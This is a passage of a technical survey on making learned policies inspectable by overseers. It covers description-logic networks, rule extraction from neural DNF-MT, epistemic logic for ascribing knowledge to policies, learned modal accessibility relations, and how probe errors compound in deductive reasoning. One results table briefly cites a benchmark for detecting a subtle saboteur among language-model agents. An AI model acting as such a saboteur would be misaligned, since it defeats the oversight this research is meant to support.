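The proof of the second half of this theorem does not give an overseer a practical way to turn any trained network into a readable formula. The proof works by grouping objects that the network cannot distinguish into classes, writing a formula for each class, and joining the formulas for the classes that the network accepts. With two concept names and one role name, the proof's upper bound on the number of classes is 4 before the first layer, 4,096 after it, and more than 2 to the power of one million after the second. Many trained networks may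 have much shorter equivalent formulas, but Dornhege leaves extracting them to future work.

All the training was supervised, so the networks received the correct output for every example and never acted for a reward. Dornhege tested them on three main kinds of task.

The puzzles in 1D-ARC show a row of coloured cells before and after a change, such as moving every block one cell to the right. The network must infer the change from three examples and apply it to a new row. Dornhege represented the cells and colours as objects, with one role linking each cell to its colour and another linking it to the next cell. The best NDLM fitted the examples in 17 of the 18 tasks and got the test right in 13. A symbolic search through short DL formulas fitted the examples in only 16 tasks but got the test right in 14. Both methods failed on four tasks, which involve comparing sizes, keeping a block's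 length, filling every second gap, or recognising odd lengths. Most of these require counting, so the limits of the logic again explain most of the failures.

*Action models* describe when an action is possible and what it changes. Dornhege trained strict networks to predict both in Blocksworld, a delivery task, a sliding-tile puzzle and a logistics task, while hiding some of the objects that each action involves. The networks learned from little data. For example, those predicting the effects of putting a block down were trained on 11 transitions from instances with five and six blocks, and their predictions were correct with ten blocks. Across all domains, including variants with fewer predicates, all 46 networks fitted their training sets, and 42 also made no errors on larger instances. Three of the four failures were in logistics, where the training instance had only two objects of each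 type and the test instance had three.

The mazes come closest to testing a policy. Given the agent's cell, the goal cell and the connections between cells, the network predicts the next step on the correct path. The mazes have no loops, so an exact description of that step is possible:

$$\exists \mathit{conn}.\mathit{Pos} \;\sqcap\; \left(\mathit{Goal} \,\sqcup\, \exists\left(\mathit{conn}|_{\neg \mathit{Pos}}\right)^{+}.\mathit{Goal}\right)$$

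This is a neighbour of the agent's cell that either is the goal or leads to it without passing back through the agent's cell. The bar restricts the role to links that end outside Pos, the concept containing the agent's cell.

Dornhege trained strict networks with four layers on paths of length 8 in 5 × 5 mazes. The networks also solved paths of that length in 6 × 6 mazes, but failed on some mazes at every tested length from 9 up. With a built-in operation for transitive closure, they solved all the tested mazes of both sizes, up to length 16. This difference is consistent with the logic, because without the closure each layer can at most double the distance over which the network combines links. However, the built-in closure's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of objects, and in a related test on simple chains it ran out of resources beyond a length of 60.

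The maze results show that a network restricted to description logic can learn to choose steps and generalise far beyond its training examples. They do not show whether it could learn this from reward alone, or whether the trained network computes anything like the formula above.

### Logic programs as policies

Other researchers write policies as logic programs, whose rules lead directly to an action. NUDGE, from 2023, learns such rules by imitating a trained neural policy. According to Baugh and colleagues, its designers must first declare which predicates may appear in a rule and in what form. NUDGE then learns a weight for each candidate rule. It can only find rules that fit these declarations, and it needs observations that already consist of objects and relations. Later systems relax parts of this design. GRAIL learns what the relations mean, and BlendRL combines logical rules with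 an ordinary neural policy. *Differentiable Logic Machines*, from 2021, build logical units into the network and can learn by reinforcement learning without declarations like NUDGE's.

Baugh and colleagues' own system, neural DNF-MT, also avoids them. Its network has a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units. Each unit receives inputs xᵢ between −1 (false) and 1 (true) and computes

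$$\hat{y} = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

With δ = 1, the unit behaves like "and", and with δ = −1 it behaves like "or". For example, if an "and" unit for "carries a key and the door is not open" has weights 6 and −6, the constant β is 6 − 12 = −6. If the agent carries a key and the door is closed, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the unit is on. If the door is open, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, so the unit is off. At the start of training δ is close to 0, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the units are strictly logical from the beginning.

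After training, a program removes the connections that make little or no difference and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, it rounds both layers and writes them out as ordinary rules. For a policy that acts partly at random, it rounds only the "and" layer and writes rules that give each action a probability.

The simplest test was a corridor of four cells in which left and right are swapped in one cell. When the agent knew its position, the extracted program had two rules: go left in the swapped cell, and go right otherwise. An agent that could see only the walls beside it could not recognise the swapped cell. Its program went right with probability 0.96 if there was a wall on the left, and chose almost at random (0.58 left, 0.42 right) if there was no wall on either side.

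The table gives the average reward per attempt, where higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF-MT | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor, position known | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Four-cell corridor, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Five-cell corridor, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Eleven-cell corridor, only walls visible | −17.63 | −17.43 | −17.36 |
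| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

The scores after extraction for those tasks come from the rounded network because running the probabilistic programs was too slow. The network's probabilities match the program's to three decimal places. Baugh and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work for neural DNF-MT in Taxi, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. In 2 of the 10 Taxi evaluations, some attempts ran out of time after extraction, which the average score does not show.

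Rounding the weights causes much of the damage when rules are extracted from a network. In one network for Door Corridor, where the agent has to open three doors in a row, the "or" unit for opening a door had three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with the smallest weight was true, the unit's sum was about −1.3, so the unit was off. Rounding made the three weights equal and raised the sum to 6, which turned the unit on. The unit for turning right was already on, so the extracted rules selected both actions at once. In blackjack, the policy's action differed from a standard reference strategy in 21% of states before extraction and 28% afterwards.

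Baugh and colleagues also used Door Corridor to test whether the learned rules could be edited. The agent learned to finish in 26 of 32 training runs, and 25 of those runs produced a working program. They then changed what the agent had to do at the goal. In one version, it had to operate the goal cell from the cell in front of it. In the other, it had to step onto the goal and then operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both without retraining. They edited a few rules for each version and loaded them back into their own network, which then finished in the minimum number of steps. They also proved that, for deterministic policies, converting between rules and rounded weights preserves the meaning in both directions.

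The proof covers only the logical layers. In Door Corridor, another network first turns a 3 × 3 view of the grid into true-or-false symbols with names such as a_3 and a_12. A program can look for a definition of each symbol based on the visible cells, but several definitions may fit. A person has to find out what a_3 represents before editing a rule that opens a door when a_3 is true.

### What can be read off each kind of policy

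In the Blocksworld example, the agent put c on the table instead of back on b. The general policy makes the reason clear. Its second rule requires n to stay at 1, and stacking c on b would raise it to 2. This explanation is complete because the agent has no other basis for its choice. Anyone can also check what the agent would do with more blocks.

A graph network trained on the same task would score each of the two possible next states. The theorem of Barceló and colleagues narrows down which first-order properties could have produced the scores, but finding the right one still takes probes and interventions. These methods can work, as in experiments Dornhege describes. Spies and colleagues studied transformers trained to solve mazes and found features for the connections between maze cells. When they changed those features, the transformers' behaviour changed in the way expected from what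 the features represented.

An NDLM would make the search easier because each of its internal quantities has the form of a concept or a role. Researchers could list the blocks that score highly on each internal concept and look for a concept that contains b and c before the first move and only b afterward. They would still have to test that concept by intervention.

Neural DNF-MT would show exactly which rule led to the move, but the rule may be hard to understand. Its blackjack program has 37 rules that define intermediate conditions and 201 that assign probabilities to actions. Many of the action rules test more than 30 conditions. The rules are also propositional, so even a short program for three blocks would have to be learned again for four.

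## Epistemic logic and what a policy knows

In one of the corridor tasks in the last section, the agent chose almost at random because it could not recognise the cell that swaps left and right. It lacked information, so better rules would not have helped. An ontology can state that a cell holds a pit, but ALC has no operator to express that the agent cannot tell whether it does. Epistemic logic, the other family of logics in the proposal, is designed to express such statements.

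### Worlds that an agent considers possible

Epistemic logic adds an operator Kᵢ to propositional logic for each agent i, and Kᵢφ means "agent i knows φ". In the usual account, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that it considers possible. The formal version, as van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) give it in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, uses a *Kripke model* M with three parts:

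- a non-empty set of *worlds*, which are complete situations;
- an *accessibility relation* Rᵢ for each agent, which contains the pair (s, t) if agent i, in world s, considers world t possible;
- a *valuation*, which fixes the basic propositions that are true in each world.

The truth condition for knowledge is

$$M, s \models K_i\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad M, t \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } t \text{ with } (s,t) \in R_i$$

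The agent considers φ possible if it does not know that φ is false, which is ¬Kᵢ¬φ.

Suppose that only two cells of the grid, (3,1) and (2,2), could hold pits. That leaves four worlds.

| World | Pits | Air in (2,1) | Air in (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | none | still | still |
| w1 | (3,1) | draught | still |
| w2 | (2,2) | draught | draught |
| w3 | both | draught | draught |

An agent can know an "or" statement without knowing either half of it. For example, when the real world is w1 and the agent has just stepped into (2,1), it feels a draught, so it considers w1, w2 and w3 possible. It knows "there is a pit in (3,1) or in (2,2)" because this is true in all three worlds, but it does not know "there is a pit in (3,1)" because this is false in w2.

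### Knowledge and belief

Five axioms describe what kind of knower an agent is. All but the first hold only if the accessibility relation has a certain shape.

| Axiom | Formula | Claim about the agent | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | it knows what follows from an implication and a premise that it knows | none |
| T | Kφ → φ | what it knows is true | every world is accessible from itself |
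| D | Kφ → ¬K¬φ | it never knows both a statement and its negation | from every world, some world is accessible |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | it knows what it knows | two steps never lead to a world that one step cannot reach |
| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | it knows what it does not know | any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

Axiom K makes every agent a perfect reasoner. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and it causes problems later. For knowledge, logicians usually add T, 4 and 5, which gives the system S5. The relation then divides the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. For belief, they replace T with D, which gives KD45, because people and machines can have false beliefs.

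If the agent's draught sensor jams and always outputs "still air", the agent in (2,1) considers only w0 possible. It believes that there are no pits and can walk into one, even if its beliefs are consistent and it is fully aware of them. T fails because the real world, w1, is not among the worlds the agent considers possible.

### ALC in modal notation

The truth condition for the knowledge operator K has the same form as the one for ∀R.C in description logic. Both require something to hold at every point that a relation leads to. *A Correspondence Theory for Terminological Logics* (Schild, 1991) proved that ALC is the multi-modal logic K₍ₘ₎ in another notation. K₍ₘ₎ allows any number of relations, and its only modal axiom is the axiom K.

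| ALC | Modal logic |
|---|---|
| object | world |
| concept name Key | a proposition that is true at some worlds |
| role opensWith | an accessibility relation |
| ∀opensWith.Key | □Key: Key is true at every accessible world |
| ∃opensWith.Key | ◇Key: Key is true at some accessible world, or "possibly Key" |

"And", "or" and "not" stay as they are. Each role has its own □ and ◇, so the definition of a passable door turns into

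$$\mathit{Door} \wedge \Diamond_{\mathit{opensWith}}\big(\mathit{Key} \wedge \Diamond_{\mathit{heldBy}}\,\mathit{Agent}\big)$$

The translation also carries over the case in which ∀opensWith.∃heldBy.Agent covered the keys and the agent because nothing opens them. Axiom D rules out the modal version, in which an agent that considers no world possible knows everything, including contradictions.

The correspondence immediately made some proofs unnecessary. Richard Ladner had shown in 1977 that reasoning in K₍ₘ₎ is PSPACE-complete. Twelve years later, two researchers took six pages to prove the same result for ALC, though it follows from Ladner's by translation. Schild also matched a larger description logic, with inverse roles, role chains and a form of transitive closure, to a modal logic for reasoning about programs. This showed that subsumption in the larger logic is decidable.

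The two proposals still differ in what they describe. The points of an ALC interpretation are objects such as doors and keys, while those of an epistemic model are whole situations, linked by a relation that reflects an agent's information. ALC does not require a role such as opensWith to satisfy T, D, 4 or 5. "The agent does not know whether d1 is passable" needs both kinds of point, because d1 has to be an object in each of several worlds. This gap motivates Baader and Laux's *Terminological Logics with Modal Operators*. Description logics represent objective facts that do not change with time, whereas a setting with several agents also requires representing belief, intention and time.

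### Ontologies with a knowledge operator

One way to combine description logic and epistemic logic is to put the operator K inside DL concepts. *Queries, Rules and Definitions as Epistemic Statements in Concept Languages* (Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues, 1993) does this for ALC. If C is a concept, KC stands for the objects that belong to C in every model of the ontology. K can also be applied to roles. The models act as possible worlds, each accessible from all the others, as in S5.

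In the section on description logic, two statements implied that a key to d2 exists, although no fact identified it. The answer to the query (∃opensWith.Key)(d2) is therefore yes. The query (∃K opensWith.K Key)(d2) requires a particular object known to be a key to d2, so its answer is no. An agent that plans to fetch the key needs the second query, because it must know which object to fetch. Donini and colleagues give a similar example, in which a university course must have a graduate student in it, although the records do not show who.

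The operator also distinguishes the two shield rules described earlier. The permissive rule allows every cell not known to hold a pit (¬K Pit), and the strict rule allows only cells known to be free of pits (K¬Pit). When the agent senses the draught in (2,1), the permissive rule lets it move to (3,1), but the strict rule does not.

*Revisiting Semantics for Epistemic Extensions of Description Logics* (Mehdi and Rudolph, 2011) extended the idea to SROIQ. One of its example queries asks for known white wines that are not known to come from a French region. The query returns an Australian Riesling even though no statement rules out a French origin, and it stops returning the wine if a statement is added that the wine comes from a French region. Queries that use K can therefore get closed-world answers, but new facts can overturn them.

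They also found that the older semantics assumes infinitely many objects, which would be a problem in a game. An ontology stating that the level contains only a, b and c becomes contradictory and therefore entails every statement. Their revised semantics allows finite worlds. They answer a query containing K by breaking it into ordinary queries that any existing OWL reasoner can handle.

In all these logics, K stands for what follows from the ontology. If a program adds every observation to the ontology, K Pit includes (3,1) as soon as the program has recorded both the draught and the still air. The policy may no longer retain the first observation by then.

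### Ascribing knowledge to a policy

To say what the policy itself knows, the worlds have to be its own possible circumstances. Critics of modal logic in computing complain that Kripke worlds have no clear counterpart in a running program, as Sergot notes in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (2008). *Interpreted systems* meet the complaint by taking as worlds the situations that the system can reach. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning about Knowledge*, treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same information in both. For a policy π, let h(m) be its internal state at moment m of some run. Then

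$$K_\pi\varphi \text{ holds at } m \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \text{ holds at every reachable } m' \text{ with } h(m') = h(m)$$

The policy needs no symbols or reasoner for this. An outside observer ascribes the knowledge to it, as one might to a thermostat. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, argue that such states of knowledge are useful for designing and analysing protocols for groups of processors. The axioms of S5 hold because "has the same internal state" is an equivalence relation.

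The internal state of a policy without memory depends only on the current observation, which here includes its position. If the policy always made the same move from the same observation, it would go right from (1,1), step back from the draught in (2,1), and repeat this forever. We therefore assume that it picks at random between right and up in (1,1), and eventually reaches (1,2). The air there is still, which is consistent with w0 and w1. The policy knows that (2,2) is free, but it does not know that (3,1) has a pit, because it would be in the same internal state if there were no pits. In (2,1), it knows only that at least one of (2,2) and (3,1) has a pit. Whether it is in (1,2) or (2,1), it does not know where the pit is.

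Suppose the policy now has one bit of memory, which switches on when the policy observes a draught in (2,1). When the policy reaches (1,2) with the bit on, the bit rules out w0, and the absence of a draught in (1,2) rules out w2 and w3. Only w1 is left, so the policy knows that there is a pit in (3,1).

The difference affects behaviour because a policy has the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same internal state. In (2,1), a step to the right is fatal in w1 and safe in w2, but the policy without memory must take that step with the same probability in both, however long it trains. An overseer can establish this limit without inspecting the policy's weights.

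What a policy knows also depends on which situations count as reachable. If every training level has a pit in (3,1) and only those levels count, even the policy without memory knows about that pit, whichever cell it is in. In a new level without the pit, the policy has the same internal states, but what it "knew" is false. This becomes a model of belief if only the training situations with the same internal state count as accessible. Axioms 4 and 5 still hold, D holds if at least one such situation exists, and T can fail. This makes precise the worry that a policy avoids (3,1) only because the training pits lay along the bottom edge.

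### Knowledge that makes no difference

A policy can have all this knowledge without using it. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with children who must work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. A child who is not very bright may have enough information to answer but fail to draw the conclusion. To act on the knowledge, the child must be able to compute it. In the terms used earlier for learned concepts, ascribed knowledge does not have to be used or be decodable by a probe. The internal state determines whether Kφ holds, so a large enough lookup table could recover the answer, but no layer has to represent that answer in a form that a linear probe can find.

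Recurrent networks make the problem worse because they carry activations from one step to the next. These activations are real numbers, and the draught in (2,1) may change one of them only in the seventh decimal place, a difference that the later layers never use. By the definition, the policy then knows about the pit in (3,1). If the definition is taken literally, such a network may know everything that follows from its whole history.

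One reply is to rely only on the negative results. The argument about (2,1) proves that if a policy does not know φ, nothing in its internal state can make it act on φ reliably. This reply is safe, but it gives an overseer no grounds for saying that a policy acts as it does *because* it knows something.

Another is to coarsen the internal state so that tiny differences no longer count. If two states are treated as indistinguishable whenever their activations are close, axioms 4 and 5 can fail because closeness is not transitive. State 1 may be close to state 2, and state 2 to state 3, while states 1 and 3 are far apart. Sorting the activations into separate clusters restores S5, but the observer then has to defend the choice of clusters, since fewer clusters mean less knowledge.

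An experiment on the network is a better way to test positive claims. Researchers could run the policy to (1,2) twice, once in w1 and once in w0, and copy the memory from the first run into the second. If the agent then avoids (3,1), even though there is no pit there, something in the copied memory affects its choice. As a control, they could copy the memory from a run with a different history but no draught. Researchers can use the ascription to decide which pairs of runs to compare.

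### Learning the relation from data

For a large network, nobody can write down which situations it can tell apart, so some researchers try to learn the accessibility relation. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, replace it with a matrix A of numbers between 0 and 1, where A(w, v) is the degree to which v is accessible from w. Propositions also have degrees of truth. Necessity, which here means knowledge, is the lowest value that any accessible world contributes:

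$$\Box\varphi(w) = \min_{v}\ \min\big(1,\; 1 - A(w,v) + \varphi(v)\big)$$

In practice they use a smooth version of the minimum, so that training can adjust every entry.

Suppose the agent in (1,2) has access to w1 at degree 1, to w0 at 0.6 and to the other two worlds at 0. "There is a pit in (3,1)" is true in w1 and false in w0. World w1 contributes 1, w0 contributes 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, and the other two contribute 1 because they are not accessible. The agent therefore knows about the pit to degree 0.4. If the training target is 1, the error is 0.6, and gradient descent reduces it by lowering the access to w0, without needing labels for the entries of the accessibility matrix.

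Sulc and Naddour tried the method on four tasks, and in each a simpler or more ordinary method did about as well.

| Task | What the relation stands for | Modal network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a subtle saboteur among six language-model agents | who can trust whom | 12 of 15 runs | 13 of 15 for its text classifier alone |
| detect jet engines close to failure (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | similar states of an engine | 0.980 | 0.988 for logistic regression |
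| put the five sentences of a story in order | which sentence can follow which | 32.7% of stories | 33.0% for a small language model |
| colour a graph so that neighbours differ | which nodes are neighbours | 29 of 30 graphs | 29 of 30 for a graph network |

The reason to use the method is therefore the relation, which people can inspect. In a direct check using graph colouring, the network recovered all 11 links of a hidden 16-node graph from 60 valid colourings and added no false ones.

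*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) gives the example closest to a policy's knowledge. Four simulated robots watch a warehouse with eight shelves and four boxes, which allows 70 arrangements. Each robot's camera covers only some shelves. The training data consist of statements such as "I know that shelf 3 is occupied" or "I do not know about shelf 5" for 28 of the 70 arrangements, and do not include camera positions. Both kinds of statement are necessary because a robot with no accessible worlds satisfies every "I know", and a robot with access to all worlds satisfies every "I do not know".

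With one weight per robot and shelf, the method found every camera's field of view in all five training runs. It then correctly answered kinds of questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether one robot knows that another knows about a shelf. Logistic regression reproduced 99% of the robots' statements about single shelves in the remaining arrangements, but for "or" questions it needed hand-made rules to combine its answers, and those rules are wrong. A version of the modal network that learned each matrix entry separately failed on the arrangements without statements, because the entries for those arrangements kept their starting values and the robots therefore appeared to know everything there.

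Sulc then jammed one robot's camera so that it always showed a box on shelf 7. The learned relation for that robot scored 0.48 on axiom T, while those for the three working robots scored at least 0.96. The low score revealed that some of the robot's beliefs were false. When training rewarded relations that satisfy S5, the faulty robot's score rose to 0.98, which almost hid the fault. For studying a policy this way, it is therefore better to measure T after training than to build it in.

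Neither work applies the method to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Doing so would be difficult because a policy, unlike the robots, does not state what it knows. Probes could supply substitute statements, such as "the activations indicate a pit in (3,1)" or "the activations do not determine whether there is one". Any errors in the probes would then carry over into the relation, and Sulc warns of the same problem with the components that supply the propositions.

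### What other agents know

With two agents, the operators can be nested. Suppose agent a stands in (2,1) and feels the draught, while agent b stands in (1,2) in still air, and each knows where the other is. Agent a considers w1, w2 and w3 possible, and agent b considers w0 and w1 possible. Neither knows where the pit is. If they pooled their observations, only w1 would remain, so they have *distributed knowledge* that the pit is in (3,1).

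Agent a also knows that b knows *whether* there is a pit in (2,2), although a does not know this itself. In w1, b feels no draught and knows that (2,2) is free. In w2 and w3, b feels a draught and knows that (2,2) holds a pit. Agent a therefore has a reason to ask b, which a description of the cells alone would not provide.

Exchanging messages does not always produce *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but she cannot be sure that he has read it. When she reads his reply, she knows that he has, but he cannot be sure that she has read the reply. Each further message adds one level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages makes the date common knowledge.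 Halpern and Moses proved that practical distributed systems cannot attain common knowledge, although they can often attain weaker versions of it.

Sulc also tested nested beliefs, with stories in which people enter and leave rooms while others move objects. A network read each story from one person's point of view and estimated which events that person saw. It was trained only on questions such as "where does Bob think the ball is?" Applying □ repeatedly then answered questions such as "where does Anne think Bob thinks the ball is?" On generated stories, accuracy was 95% for one level of belief and 79% for four. Without the modal step, the same network fell from 68% to 38%, and a large language model, gpt-oss 120B, fell from 95% to 66%. An exact rule makes no errors on the generated stories when it is given who saw what, so the network's contribution is extracting that information from the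 text.

Reasoning of this kind is PSPACE-complete when there is more than one agent, as is reasoning in ALC without a TBox. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) avoids some of this computation with an operator for "all that agent A knows is φ". If the starting description covers everything that A knows, including everything that A takes B to know, questions about nested knowledge reduce to propositional logic. Propositional reasoning is still hard in the worst case, but there are good methods for restricted forms of it. Few designers could give such a complete description of a trained network.

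Planning takes even more computation. *Epistemic planning* looks for actions that lead from one state of knowledge to another. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a father has to collect a birthday present but does not know which of two post offices has it. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ states. A planner that allows for ignorance works with *belief states*, which are sets of states, and there can be up to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ of them. If each of ten cells in the grid may or may not contain a pit, there are 1,024 possible arrangements of pits and about 10³⁰⁸ sets of arrangements.

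With other agents present, the number of distinct situations has no upper bound, because two worlds can agree on every pit and still differ in what agent b knows, or in what b thinks agent a knows. In the general case, no program can decide whether a plan exists. A single agent among fixed pits avoids most of this difficulty because it can keep one list of possible pit arrangements and cross some off after each observation, although the list doubles in length with each additional uncertain cell.

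## Deductive closure when the concepts are uncertain

An agent that has felt a draught in (2,1) and still air in (1,2) has enough information to infer that there is a pit in (3,1). Suppose a probe reads those two observations from the activations of the agent's network and passes them to a reasoner, which derives the pit. Whether anyone should rely on the result depends on the probe's readings, which are sometimes wrong.

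### What an agent stores and what follows

The *deductive closure* of a set of statements A, written Cn(A), is the set of all statements that follow from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions that the operator Cn must meet.

| Condition | Formula | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A ⊆ Cn(A) | the closure contains the draught in (2,1) itself |
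| Monotony | if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B) | no later observation can remove the pit in (3,1) |
| Iteration | Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A) | adding the pit to the input and running the reasoner again yields nothing new |

Closed-world reasoning violates monotony because it sometimes has to withdraw conclusions. A closure is also infinite. For instance, it contains "(3,1) holds a pit or d1 is red" and infinitely many longer statements of this kind. A reasoner therefore never writes out the closure, but checks whether a given statement belongs to it.

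*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) builds on Hector Levesque's distinction between *explicit* beliefs, which an agent actively holds, and *implicit* beliefs, which follow from them. An agent's explicit beliefs form its *belief base*, a plain list of statements. A separate *common ground* holds background information that all agents share. The agent considers possible every state that fits the common ground and makes everything in its base true, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all these states. For example, if its base contains p and the common ground contains "p implies q", the agent implicitly believes q, even if neither contains q itself.

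Lorini also proved that, with an empty common ground, an agent implicitly believes exactly the closure of its base, at least for statements that do not themselves mention beliefs. Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to any common ground χ. For a base K and statements without belief operators, the result is

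$$\text{the agent implicitly believes } \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \in \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{\chi\})$$

In the grid, K holds the two observations, χ holds the rule about draughts, and the closure contains the pit in (3,1). Engesser and colleagues used implicit beliefs to shield a learning agent, but their simulator wrote correct observations directly into the base. If the observations come from a neural network instead, some may be wrong.

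Closure also brings back the problem of logical omniscience, because it assumes perfect reasoning, which real agents lack. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention attackers who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker would know the factors, because they follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic.

Halpern and Pucella compare four remedies. The first lists the statements that the agent knows. The second requires the agent to be aware of a statement to know it. The third lets the agent treat worlds that break the laws of logic as possible. The fourth defines knowledge by an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a statement.

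The algorithmic version fits a policy well, because a probe is an algorithm of this kind. Such an algorithm is *sound* only if every "Yes" is true in all the worlds that the agent considers possible, so a probe that errs 5% of the time is not sound. In their most general forms, all four remedies can represent any finite set of statements as what the agent knows, so none of them predicts which consequences a particular network draws. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

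### The argument for using closure

The case for running a reasoner on extracted symbols has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The symbols read from the network are true of the situation.
2. The axioms of the ontology are true of the task.
3. The reasoner is sound, so whatever it derives really follows from its input.
4. Therefore the derived facts are true.
5. Therefore an overseer can hold the agent to them, and count an action that ignores them as a mistake.

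The derived facts must be true if the premises are. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, gives a formal counterpart called *belief correctness*, which requires that the agents' explicit beliefs be true and that the actual state fit the common ground. Implicit beliefs then satisfy axiom T, meaning they are true as well.

The premise about the symbols is the weakest. Even in DoorKey, the concept predictor that Ye and colleagues trained with 300 labels got 5% of its values wrong.

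The axioms can fail when the task changes. Suppose a new level contains fans, which also cause draughts. The draught in (2,1) no longer proves that there is a pit next to it, so the conclusion about (3,1) may be false. The still air in (1,2) still proves that (2,2) is free, because pits still cause draughts. Only the derivations that use the false axiom become unreliable. A game's designer can guarantee the axioms by writing the rules, but nobody can guarantee them for a robot in a warehouse.

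Soundness is the safest premise when the reasoner is symbolic. *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks* (Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, 2020) states that every conclusion of formal inference is correct with certainty. This assumes correct input. The argument does not require the reasoner to find every consequence, because a reasoner that misses some still derives only true facts. The permissive shield rule does require the reasoner to find every consequence, because it allows any cell not known to hold a pit and so treats a missing proof as permission.

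The truth of the derived facts is not enough to justify holding the agent to them, because a network may represent A, and apply the rule "A implies B" in some situations, without representing B in this one. For example, the layer that infers pits from draughts may come before the layer that retrieves earlier observations from memory. Probes would then find the remembered draught in (2,1) and the pits that the network had inferred from a current draught. They would not find the pit in (3,1), which is in the closure, because the network does not represent it.

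The philosopher Isaac Levi described a closed set of beliefs as what someone is *committed* to believe, which is usually more than they do believe. This makes sense for people, who can accept a rule and then fail to apply it. A policy has not accepted any rules, so the overseer needs another reason to hold it to the closure. One possible reason is that the policy has the necessary information. If the readings and the axioms are correct in every situation the policy can reach, then all situations with the same internal state give the same readings and hence the same true conclusion. The policy therefore knows about the pit in the last section's sense, in which an observer ascribes knowledge to it, although it may be unable to use that knowledge.

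Suppose the reasoner derives a pit in (3,1), but a probe trained to detect that pit gives a negative result. Checking whether the pit exists in the simulator can narrow down the cause. If there is no pit, an observation or an axiom must be wrong. If there is one, either the probe missed it or the network never inferred it, and deciding between these requires experiments on the network.

### How errors add up

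If five detectors are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Without independence, a theorem that Adams and Levine stated in 1975 still gives a guaranteed minimum. They define the *uncertainty* u of a statement as the probability that it is false. For a conclusion C that follows from premises P₁ to Pₙ,

$$u(C) \le u(P_1) + u(P_2) + \dots + u(P_n)$$

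Five premises with an uncertainty of 5% each give a conclusion that is at least 75% likely to be true.

| Detectors, each right 95% of the time | All right, if errors are independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 12 | 54% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

The DoorKey predictor has 12 concepts, so with a 5% error rate on each, it could describe the state entirely correctly only about half the time. For all the detectors to be right at the same time in 95% of cases, each would need to be 99% accurate if there were five, or 99.75% accurate if there were twenty.

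The reliability of a single conclusion depends on the number of premises in its derivation. In belief revision, a *kernel* is a minimal set of statements that implies a conclusion. A kernel for the conclusion that there is a pit in (3,1) contains two readings and the rule about draughts. If the rule is certain and each reading is 95% likely to be true, the pit is at least 90% likely, however many other detectors the system has. The closure as a whole is less reliable, because it contains a false statement if any reading is false.

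A detector's accuracy can also differ greatly from the chance that its reports are true. Suppose 100 cells out of 2,000 are draughty, and a detector classifies 95% of the draughty cells and 95% of the still ones correctly. It reports a draught in 95 of the draughty cells and in 95 of the 1,900 still ones, so half of its reports are false. Every derivation that starts from a reported draught then has a premise with only a 50% chance of being true.

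Errors also accumulate over time. If an agent records the air in each new cell with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, the probability that its knowledge base contains at least one false entry after 20 cells is 64%. Because the logic is monotonic, later observations cannot remove any conclusion drawn from that entry. A false record of still air is especially dangerous because the agent wrongly concludes that all the neighbouring cells are free of pits.

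Probes on the same network are unlikely to fail independently, because they read the same activations and an unfamiliar situation can cause errors in several of them at once. If their errors tend to coincide, fully correct descriptions are more common than in the figures for independent errors, up to a limit of 95% for any number of detectors. But the errors then cluster in unusual situations, where an overseer most needs a reliable warning.

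### Why a probability threshold does not solve the problem

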